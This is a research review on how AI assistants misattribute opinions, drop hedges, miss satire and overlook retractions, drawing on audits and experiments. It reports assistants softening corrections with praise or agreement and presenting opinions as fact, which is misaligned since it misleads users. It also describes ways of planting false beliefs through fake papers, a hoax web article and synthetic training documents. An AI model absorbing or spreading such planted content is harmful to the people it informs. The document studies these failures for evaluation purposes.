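Models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. So the name of a source can affect an answer, as the words "someone said" did in the earlier hearsay experiment. But neither table rejects the other's claim or reports it second-hand, and the models could only pick an option, so they couldn't explain whose claim it was.

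### Recasting a passage as someone's opinion

Developers can also change how a model treats a passage by presenting all of it as one person's view. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, put "Bob said" before a passage and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion" to get models to rely on the passage instead of memory. A model needs Bob's words to answer a question about his opinion, even if it could answer a plain factual question without them.

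To test this, they replaced the right answer in each passage with a false one and used only questions that the model could already answer. They then compared how often it gave the original answer (*p*ₒ) and the substituted one (*p*ₛ):

> memorisation ratio = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

For GPT-3.5, the ratio fell from 35.2 percent with a plain prompt to 11.0 percent with the Bob prompt. It fell to 3.0 percent when the prompt also included worked examples containing false facts and an instruction to read the passage. For the small Llama 2 model, the Bob prompt alone lowered the ratio from 44.6 to 16.4 percent.

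The method helps a model report what a passage contains, but the score depends only on the answer itself, such as a name, and not on whether the output presents it as Bob's opinion. If an assistant used Bob in its hidden prompt and showed the user only the answer, it would turn a reported claim into an assertion.

The experiment also didn't include passages in which Bob rejects a claim or repeats someone else's. A passage such as "Bob said, 'My neighbour says garlic drops cure ear infections'" would be a harder test, because the right answer is that Bob hasn't given an opinion.

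*Know Or Not* (2025), a software library for testing whether models stay within a given set of facts, adapts the earlier prompt and adds the missing attribution. The model must frame its answer as what "this person would say or believe", include a citation, and not add opinions that the person hasn't stated.

### Recognising a false claim and failing to correct it

The last section described models that recognised a rebuttal when asked about it but flagged it as misinformation anyway. A similar gap exists between checking a fact and correcting a user who has it wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares three kinds of request containing the same false statement. A user asks whether it is true, a student asks for study resources about it, or a professor asks for academic papers on it.

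The experiment tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Models often challenged a statement less when the user wanted resources than when the user asked whether it was true. The gap was smallest for two Qwen 3.5 models. Overall, 65.3 percent of the responses to students and professors contained some correction.

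Many of the corrections were hard to find or hard to interpret:

- 29.4 percent of the responses mixed correction with praise or agreement, rising to 60.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models tended to put the agreement first.
- The responses averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained any correction.
- Fewer than half of the responses that corrected the user typically said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest used indirect wording, such as calling it an oversimplification.

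Models also corrected false statements less often when the user attributed them to a textbook than to a friend. Trusting textbooks more may be reasonable in general, because they are more reliable.

A further experiment with 300 people tested whether such corrections work. Participants rated a false statement's accuracy before and after reading a model's response. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 46.7 percent of the time after reading an explicit refutation, and 28.7 percent of the time after an indirect correction. Results were similar for German speakers, but Chinese speakers changed their ratings significantly only after responses that mixed agreement with an indirect correction.

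In these tests, the false claims came from users, not retrieved pages, so the results don't show that a model would weaken a refutation it had just read. They do suggest that a support check could pass a response because it contains a correction, even though many users would miss or misunderstand it.

Starting the response with "Wait a minute" made models correct more false statements, and in English some models did as well as when they were asked directly. It also made models challenge some true statements.

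### Why might the rejection get lost?

**The question assumes the claim.** Researchers have tested this explanation most directly. Amirshahi and colleagues asked each question neutrally and in two loaded forms. For a useless treatment, the form that assumed the wrong answer began "My doctor told me that" the treatment works, then asked for details of how. The form that assumed the right answer said the user had heard the claim and didn't believe it. For effective treatments, they swapped the two wordings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the general health questions.

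| Model | No document, right assumption | No document, wrong assumption | Helpful document, right assumption | Helpful document, wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 66.7 | 97.4 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.2 | 66.7 | 96.9 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 63.0 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 81.6 | 51.8 | 98.2 | 84.3 |
| Phi-4 | 74.1 | 55.5 | 96.9 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 | 59.2 | 95.2 | 89.1 |

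Without a document, every model was less accurate when the question contained a wrong assumption, though with only 27 questions, each one counts for nearly four percentage points. A helpful document removed most of this effect, and all of it for GPT-5 and Claude. On COVID-19 questions, when models had a helpful document, whether the assumption was right or wrong made no consistent difference. GPT-5 scored higher with the wrong assumption (95.8 percent) than with the right one (86.0 percent).

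The loaded forms also differ in more than their assumptions. One cites a doctor and asks for an explanation, while the other invites the model to agree with the user's doubts. Reporting results for the useless treatments separately would help here too, because the wrong-assumption form cites a doctor only for those treatments.

Dutta and colleagues found a much stronger effect when someone stated the false claim outright. They gave three small models a false correction, either alone or with a checked passage that contradicted it. The passage raised the number of answers containing the right fact from 7 to only 33 of 115. The largest of the three, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, got 12 of 18 right with the passage, compared with 21 of 97 for the other two. The test included no large models, so the problem may be smaller in current assistants.

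**The page repeats the claim more often than it rejects it.** A page about a myth may state the myth in its title, quote it twice and reject it once. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, show one way in which this could matter. They measured how likely 26 models were to produce a given sentence, with and without that sentence earlier in the prompt:

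> effect = average log-probability per token with the sentence in the prompt − the same average without it

Models became more likely to respond with a sentence if it appeared in the prompt, even if it was false. For example, they became more likely to answer "Tokyo is part of France" when asked which country Tokyo is in. The effect was smaller in larger models. Switching off 2 to 4 percent of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between words, reduced the effect without harming performance. However, a false sentence can become more likely and still be less likely than the right answer. The prompts also asserted the false sentence instead of rejecting it.

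Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could outweigh a source's credibility. When they showed a social media user's table twice and a government table once, every model favoured the repeated table. The repetition shifted preferences by an average of 30 percentage points, nearly as much as attributing the two copies to different users (34 points). Naming both users above a single copy shifted preferences by only 6 points, so repeating the text had more influence than the number of users credited with it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough.

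These experiments test repetition only for asserted claims. It would be easy to vary how often the garlic page repeats the claim it rejects.

Short answers leave out qualifications. A one-word "no" can preserve a refutation, but a one-word answer can't convey that a neighbour recommends the drops and the author takes no position. Wan and colleagues' yes-or-no answers and Schuster and colleagues' multiple-choice options therefore couldn't show whether models keep such details. Dutta and colleagues varied the maximum length of answers and found little change in how often models got plain answers right, but those answers were short facts without qualifications.

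A better test would give a model the same hedged or second-hand claim, ask for answers of different lengths, and count how often the answers kept the "may" or the speaker's name. But longer answers may not solve the problem for users. The responses in *Pushback in a Haystack* were long enough for a clear correction, and many readers still believed the false statement after reading them.

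## How often do deployed assistants present someone else's view as fact?

In the one large study that measured this directly, about 6 percent of answers to news questions had a serious problem separating opinion from fact. The study tested products from mid-2025. Other audits have checked how well assistants follow their sources, but they didn't count this error separately.

### Ratings by 271 journalists

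The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated them without being told which assistant had written them.

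Of the 2,709 answers, 45 percent had at least one significant issue. The most common was poor sourcing, at 31 percent, which includes answers with no links and answers whose links don't support the text. Gemini accounts for much of this, with significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, compared with about 18 percent for the other three assistants combined.

The journalists also judged whether each answer was clear about "what is someone's opinion and what is fact".

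| Assistant | Answers | Significant issues | Some issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 51 (7.5%) | 131 (19.3%) |
| Copilot | 675 | 40 (5.9%) | 100 (14.8%) |
| Gemini | 675 | 41 (6.1%) | 122 (18.1%) |
| Perplexity | 681 | 44 (6.5%) | 121 (17.8%) |
| All four | 2,709 | 176 (6.5%) | 474 (17.5%) |

Gemini was by far the worst at sourcing but about average at keeping opinions apart from facts. An assistant's links are therefore a poor guide to whether it presents opinions as facts.

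In 107 of the 176 significant cases, the problem involved content from the journalist's own broadcaster. That is 4.8 percent of the 2,221 answers that used or referred to such content. This may be the more reliable figure, because the journalists could more easily check what their own organisation had published.

### Whose opinion was it?

The EBU gives many examples in which an answer lost or changed the holder of a view.

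| Subject | Who held the view | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| What NATO does | Alexandr Vondra, a Czech politician | Copilot stated it as fact |
| How Trump calculated tariffs | The White House | Copilot stated it as fact, though several economists had refuted it |
| Ukraine's minerals deal | Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister | ChatGPT credited it to President Zelensky |
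| The Los Angeles fires | Clair Barnes, a climate researcher | Copilot credited it to the German broadcaster ZDF |
| Nvidia's role in AI | Tom Simonts, a financial economist | Gemini credited it to the Belgian broadcaster VRT |

Copilot's NATO answer is a clear case of attitude loss. It said that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", citing an interview with Vondra. Czech Radio's evaluator objected that Copilot had turned the interviewee's words into facts. The user has no reason to suspect that the statement came from a politician.

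In other cases, the answer attributes a view to the wrong source. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Gemini described the "expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities". The BBC had reported what experts thought about the risk, and Gemini treated the BBC as one of the experts. Gemini also told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that "critics, including SVT" argued that Orbán had undermined democratic institutions. SVT called this "deeply troubling" because it had not criticised Orbán.

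The broadcasters' wording may have encouraged some of these errors, because each question began with a request such as "Use SVT sources where possible." The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Evaluators found incorrect or unverifiable statements about sources in 54 percent of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4 percent of any other assistant's. Most people probably don't name a broadcaster when they ask about the news, so they may see fewer views wrongly credited to one. The request is less likely to explain the NATO error, in which Copilot left out the speaker.

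Perplexity once attributed a denial to a source that had taken no position. It found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not.

### Opinions added by the assistant

The journalists also looked for *editorialisation*, where an assistant adds a judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. They found significant cases in 141 of the 2,221 answers that used or referred to the broadcaster's content (6 percent). Gemini had the highest rate, at 11 percent. In one example, ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for the claim that Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed, methods" to set tariffs, although RTBF had used neither adjective.

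This differs from attitude loss because the opinion wasn't in the source, but a user who doesn't open the link can't tell the difference. The two 6 percent figures shouldn't be added, since one answer can have both faults.

A confident tone makes both errors harder to notice. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, in its own voice, that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics". Of 3,113 questions, including extra ones on local issues, assistants declined to answer only 17. A BBC evaluator complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation where a good journalist would have said "we don't know".

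Gemini rejected a true claim just as confidently. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception that might have come from science fiction films or misinformation. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station after a spacecraft malfunction. The answer had no links, so we can't tell whether Gemini misread a page or relied on its training.

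### What the 6 percent covers

The figure is in some ways broader than attitude loss. It includes any failure to make clear whose opinion an answer contains, as well as jokes presented as fact, which a later section covers.

In other ways it is narrower. The bird flu answer appears in the report's discussion of sourcing, not of opinion. The journalists were also asked about opinions, so a factual claim that had lost its hedge could end up in another category. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, for example, the US Geological Survey estimated a 35 percent probability that the death toll was between 10,000 and 100,000. Gemini told RTVE that the survey had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000", but left out the probability. The EBU discusses this answer under missing context, a category in which 14 percent of answers had significant issues. Most of those answers may not have involved lost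 hedges, so the 14 percent can't simply be added to the 6 percent.

Some journalists may also have been stricter than others. The share of answers with significant opinion problems ranged from 1 to 17 percent across broadcasters, each of which rated only about 120 answers per language. Project teams rechecked the problems that journalists had marked as significant, which would remove false alarms but find few missed errors. The EBU doesn't report how often two journalists agreed on the rating of the same answer. The raters also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants had misrepresented, although hiding the assistants' names would have reduced any bias towards particular companies.

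### Has the error become rarer?

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of the answers it reviewed that had significant opinion problems fell from 12 percent (about 43 of 362) to 3 percent (about 7 of 237), with Copilot and Gemini improving most.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain a drop this large, but the two tests weren't identical. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, which would normally make improvement harder. But the organisers chose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories. The BBC result also covers only English.

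The figures are old for such fast-changing products. ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published them. Advanced Television still cited them in July 2026 in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a story about the EBU's demands for accountability from AI companies.

### A senator's opinion becomes a fact

Journalists also use assistants to search documents they have collected. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this with 300 documents about efforts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them) the same five questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100 documents, so the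 test produced 40 answers.

Twelve answers (30 percent) contained at least one *hallucination*, which here means something the documents didn't support. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM. The tools often added unsupported descriptions of the documents, such as who a text was written for, or failed to make clear whose view they were repeating. Few of the hallucinations were invented names or numbers.

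Hagar and colleagues call the second problem "attribution drift from opinion to statement". The tool presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers, and it presented concerns quoted in a news article as its own. Some answers included a phrase such as "is seen as" but didn't identify who held that view.

ChatGPT and NotebookLM retrieved passages from the documents, while Gemini received the full documents in its prompt. Attribution drift occurred with both methods, so cutting documents into chunks can't be the only cause.

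Hagar and colleagues didn't count cases of drift. They used an existing list of hallucination types that had no category for it, so they put almost everything they found under "miscellaneous". Drift occurred with both methods, so it must have affected at least 2 of the 40 answers (5 percent) and at most the 12 that contained hallucinations (30 percent). One person did all the annotation, and all the questions were about TikTok. The researchers describe the findings as "directional".

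### Would the largest audit notice?

The EBU left out Google's AI Overviews because they often didn't appear for its news questions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied them on a much larger scale in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into factual claims and compared each one with the pages its overview cited. It gave each of 98,020 claims one of five labels.

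| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The pages directly support the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less precise terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported, and these make up 11.0 percent of all claims. They didn't collect the text of social media pages, and if those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Two people checked 100 of the model's labels and, after settling their differences, agreed with 98.

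The labels are therefore reliable as defined, but none isolates attitude loss. Suppose an overview tells users to put the garlic drops in their ears, citing the clinic's list of things not to do. In the first of their published prompts, Xu and colleagues instruct the model to leave out "advice, instructions, recommendations to the reader", so the audit would discard the sentence before checking it. It would have discarded "Hold the person down" from the seizure snippet for the same reason.

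If the overview stated that "Garlic drops cure ear infections", the audit would check the claim. The result would depend on the cited page:

- A page that calls the cure a myth contradicts the claim, so the label should be "incorrect". But this label also covers ordinary factual errors, such as an overview that had the Artemis II spacecraft orbiting the Moon when its sources described a flyby.
- For a page that quotes the neighbour, the prompt has no rule. The model might choose "clear" because the words match, or "omitted" because the author doesn't vouch for them.
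- If the page says that the drops "may" cure some infections, the model might choose "vague", which counts as supported.

The first prompt instructs the model to keep a speaker's name if the overview includes one, so that "John Smith said the law would take effect in July 2026" doesn't become a plain claim about the law. This prevents the audit from adding attitude loss, but it doesn't help if the overview has already dropped the name.

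A small change might fix this. The second prompt already includes a rule, marked "CRITICAL", to check that each number belongs to the right person or thing. A similar rule could check that each opinion is attributed to the right speaker. Xu and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could add the rule and rerun the audit. The sample isn't ideal for this, though, because about half of the searches were about sports and only 162 overviews were about politics.

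### Propaganda and conspiracy theories

Two other studies from 2026 asked assistants about false stories. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each story. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true, such as "why did this happen?" In July 2026, they put the questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

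Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately in the body and reach the right conclusion. Of the chatbots' 180 answers, 12 (6.7 percent) did not challenge the story. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results (15 percent), where the only relevant links repeated the falsehood.

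AI summaries at the top of search results debunked most of the stories but failed more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries usually succeeded, while Bing's usually failed. But the test included only 62 summaries, and Bing showed one for fewer than half of the 30 questions. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still contained useful context and links.

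NPR compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact checks, not with the pages the assistants had retrieved. An assistant that failed might therefore have ignored a page that refuted the story (attitude loss) or accurately repeated a page that endorsed it. Some evidence supports the second explanation for Anthropic's Claude, which cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Abu-Fadel describes separate research in which models rejected false stories 93 percent of the time if a certified fact-checker had covered them, and 76 percent if none had.

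Some chatbots did identify the source of a claim. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media". Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

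The other study, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026), looked at a week of Google results from January 2026. The searches concerned chemtrails, the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to modify the weather, and 15-minute cities, an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents. The overviews generally debunked both theories, but often did little more than call them misinformation.

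False claims appeared as one side of a legitimate debate in 12.5 percent of the overviews on 15-minute cities. One overview described control as the aspect "where critics focus their backlash" and said it made convenience hard to tell apart from surveillance. The word "critics" attributes the view to someone else but doesn't indicate whether they are right. If the cited pages had called the theory false, the overview would have presented a refuted claim as a disputed one. Some of the cited pages may have promoted the theory, however, so the 12.5 percent doesn't show how often this happened. One overview linked to a prominent conspiracy theorist's book on Amazon.

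### What range do the studies support?

It would be a mistake to average these percentages, because the researchers counted different things and compared the answers with different evidence.

| Study | What the percentage counts | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Answers with significant opinion problems | 6% | Journalists' knowledge and the cited sources |
| Hagar and colleagues | Answers with any hallucination | 30% | Documents supplied by the researchers |
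| Xu and colleagues | Unsupported claims | 11.0% | All the pages an overview cited |
| NPR | Chatbot answers that didn't challenge a false story | 6.7% | NewsGuard's fact checks |
| Kasianenko and colleagues | Overviews presenting false claims as a legitimate side | 12.5% | The researchers' analysis of one topic |

The EBU and NPR figures are similar only by coincidence, because NPR deliberately chose false stories while the EBU didn't try to trick the assistants.

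The error rate depends on whether claims or overviews are counted. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0 percent of claims were unsupported, but overviews contained about 13 claims on average, and 58.1 percent of overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

The measured rate depends on the method as much as on the unit. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 5.2 percent of health claims were unsupported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which examined 3,474 AI Overviews on medical questions, estimates that about 43 percent of the cited statements it could score were unsupported, after correcting for overly strict software. One likely reason for the gap is that this study checked statements against the text cited for them, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. The questions also differed, and the trending searches used by Xu and colleagues produced only 74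 overviews on health.

Only the EBU study supports an estimate of how often assistants present opinions as facts. In mid-2025, free assistants answering news questions did this in about 6 percent of answers if only serious problems count, and 24 percent if minor ones count too. The TikTok test's range of 5 to 30 percent is consistent with these figures but too wide to refine them. There is no comparable estimate of how often assistants drop hedges, reverse warnings or turn refutations into support, or for the assistants people use now.

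The rate a person encounters also depends on what they ask. The EBU found significant issues other than sourcing in 40 percent of answers about whether Orbán is a dictator, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

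## Do assistants notice that a source is a joke, a fiction or withdrawn?

Assistants often don't notice. If a document contains a clear sign, such as the word "retracted", a model can usually find it when asked but may leave it out of an ordinary summary. If the sign is only on another page, a model without web search usually misses it.

Suppose a medical paper reports that garlic drops cured 48 of 50 ear infections, but the authors admit in the methods section that they invented the patients. That admission changes how every other sentence in the paper should be read. A RAG system that retrieves only the results would miss it, just as it could miss the clinic's "do not" heading. Reading the whole paper would solve the problem.

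Suppose a journal retracts a genuine paper two years after publishing it. Copies downloaded before the retraction don't mention it, so even careful reading won't reveal it. The system has to check elsewhere, such as the journal's website.

### A disease that doesn't exist

Bixonimania is an invented condition in which blue light from screens supposedly darkens the skin around the eyes. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made it up to see whether chatbots would repeat it. They introduced the name in a blog post in March 2024. On 26 April and 6 May, they posted two fake papers on a preprint server, a website for research that has not been peer reviewed.

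The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and neither the university nor its city exists. One title ended with "an RCT with an r-BS design" (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial). The acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy and a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a character in *The Simpsons*. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the methods section described the whole paper, including its 50 participants, as made up.

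Chatbots soon presented the invented disease as real. The table combines details from Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* and Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, which both draw on an April 2026 report in Nature.

| Chatbot | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | April 2024 | "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition" |
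| Google Gemini | April 2024 | A condition caused by "excessive exposure to blue light" |
| ChatGPT | April 2024 | Told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it |
| ChatGPT | March 2026 | "Probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" |
| ChatGPT | A few days later | A real disease |

Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned a lot of screen time. OpenAI told Nature that its technology had become better at providing accurate medical information.

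Human researchers made the same mistake. A study of dark skin around the eyes, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, cited one of the fake papers and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. After *Nature* contacted *Cureus*, the journal retracted the study in March 2026 because of three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease".

The *Cureus* study made the fiction harder to detect because its readers would have had to follow the reference to the fake paper to find the clues. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation also made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, but the experiment could not test this separately.

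### Did the answers come from search or from training?

A chatbot could have learned about the disease in training or found it through a web search while answering, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how text from the web gets into training data, but she also notes that chatbots now take in live information from the internet.

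The early answers more likely came from search than from training data, because developers normally collect training data months before they release a model, and these chatbots were discussing bixonimania within weeks. The first fake paper appeared on 26 April, so an answer from earlier that month could only have relied on the team's blogging and would not show that a chatbot had overlooked the admission in the methods section. ChatGPT's answers from 2026 could have come from either search or training data. Asking the same question with web search switched off, and saving the pages retrieved when it was on, would help to determine which.

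A disclaimer may work when a model reads a document but not when the model trains on it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B on documents that supported a false claim. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as that a golfer rejected a move to another league in 2022, to "egregious" ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They then added signs that the material was false.

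| Sign in the training material | Effect |
|---|---|
| A line at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Weakened belief in egregious facts, with little or no effect on the others |
| The same line, plus a list of what was false | About the same |
| Conversations in which the model had instructions to pretend that the false facts were true | No belief in the facts once the instructions were gone |

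When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false. Training on those documents still implanted the more plausible false claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that either the models didn't apply this ability during training, or they recognised the documents as false and absorbed the contents anyway. Labelling each document as a fake from "Makebelievistan" didn't prevent the models from absorbing the plausible claims either.

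This suggests that a model trained on a made-up paper might still learn its false claims, even if the paper includes a sentence disclosing that it is made up. But models in the experiment typically began to adopt a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while the bixonimania team wrote two papers and a couple of blog posts. However, most of the facts in the experiment conflicted with what Llama had already learned. A newly invented word has no such conflict, so fewer documents might be enough.

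Models tend to give up false facts more easily when the facts come from a prompt than when training has implanted them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) put 80 false facts in a model's instructions and then argued against each one in four conversations. After two rebuttals, the original model still held the false fact in 0.6 percent of conversations, compared with 47 to 55 percent for versions that had received further training. Slocum and colleagues also found that models often abandoned facts from a prompt during a debate but kept most of the facts implanted by training. A user who challenges an assistant about a retrieved fiction may therefore get a correction, at least if the model knows enough about the subject to doubt the claim.

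### Satire without a label

Unlike the fake papers, satire usually doesn't say explicitly that it is made up, because that would spoil the joke. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) describes satirical news as having a narrator whose views differ from those the article is meant to convey. For example, the narrator of a satirical column might thank the government for ending hospital queues by closing the hospital. The reader is supposed to see that the author doesn't approve of the closure.

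The paper's method asks a model to identify the kind of narrator (such as a naive one who misses what is obviously wrong), what the narrator presents on the surface, what the author means, and how the gap between them creates the satire. The model can also search the web, because Australian satire often depends on local politicians, recent events and slang. In such cases, a page's attitude depends on knowledge that the page doesn't contain. But the model only has to explain articles already known to be satirical, while an assistant must first notice the satire.

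Readers often recognise satire by where it appears, and that clue disappears if another website republishes the article. Soon after AI Overviews launched in May 2024, one overview recommended eating a small rock every day. The advice came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, but a geological software company had republished the article on its website. Another overview suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, which came from an old joke on Reddit.

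Liz Reid, Google's head of search, said that few serious pages discuss eating rocks, so the system had little besides satire to use. Google then limited AI Overviews' use of satire and of forum posts that could lead to misleading advice.

Those errors are old, but similar ones occurred a year later in the EBU's study of news answers, where Perplexity used a satirical column about Tesla as a factual source. The EBU's 6 percent figure includes such cases but doesn't show how common they were.

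*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, checks whether a model presents as fact any satire it may have picked up in training. It pairs each question with a satirical answer and asks the model the question seriously. If the question assumes something absurd, the model must not answer as if that were true. The model doesn't receive the satirical page, so passing this test wouldn't show that it can recognise satire in its search results.

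A hoax from February 2026 is better evidence of how assistants treat a joke they have just retrieved. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a fake article for his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, while Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The one-day delay points to web search rather than training, despite the title of Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), which quotes Germain's account.

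Chatbots sometimes noted that Germain's article might be a joke. When he added the words "this is not satire", they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a single sentence can affect how an assistant treats a whole page, even when the sentence is false.

In the hot-dog hoax, Germain asserted the claim in his article and eventually added that it wasn't a joke. An assistant that took the article literally therefore read it correctly but was wrong to trust it, so the hoax isn't a clear case of attitude loss. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes a more harmful example of misplaced trust, in which AI reviews of a medical product relied on a fake study that a company had put online.

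### Papers that a journal has withdrawn

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and usually marks its own copy, but other copies may stay unchanged. The paper's authors may disagree with the decision. A retraction also doesn't always mean that the findings are false, since a plagiarised finding, for example, may still be correct. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, analysed the reasons for about 12,700 retractions, many of which had more than one. Errors or unreliable results were among the reasons in 27 percent of cases, plagiarism in 11 percent and duplicate publication in 10 percent.

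Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without web access on 161 retracted papers. To give the models a good chance, he chose papers that had received a lot of attention online and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave each model the title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted.

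| Model | Retracted papers identified |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

All three models gave the wrong answer for 125 of the papers. They often explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which was true but didn't answer the question. Even when they answered correctly, their detailed explanations were usually wrong. Gemma said a paper on superconductivity was retracted partly because of fabricated data, which the journal's notice did not mention.

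A label in the document seems to help models notice a retraction. Thelwall also tested 34,070 papers that were supposed to be sound, but three had titles beginning with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text of these three, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts. The sample is tiny, but the rate is much higher than the 12 to 18 percent.

The models rarely made the opposite error. With the full text, they wrongly described a sound paper as retracted in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers (0.1 percent). But a study of 21 chatbots, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, found many more false alarms when the author was notorious. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave the chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted and 50 sound ones by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. The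 chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and labelled almost 18 percent of Boldt's sound papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5 percent of papers by other people named J. Boldt. They may have been guessing from the author's reputation instead of recalling each paper's status.

One reason models don't know about retractions is that their training data may not mention them. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 115 of the 145 he sampled (79 percent), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model trained only on peS2o could not learn about those retractions. Most models also train on other text, though, and Gracia doesn't show that their answers come from the collections he studied. He used an AI model for almost all the reading and classification,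 with little human checking.

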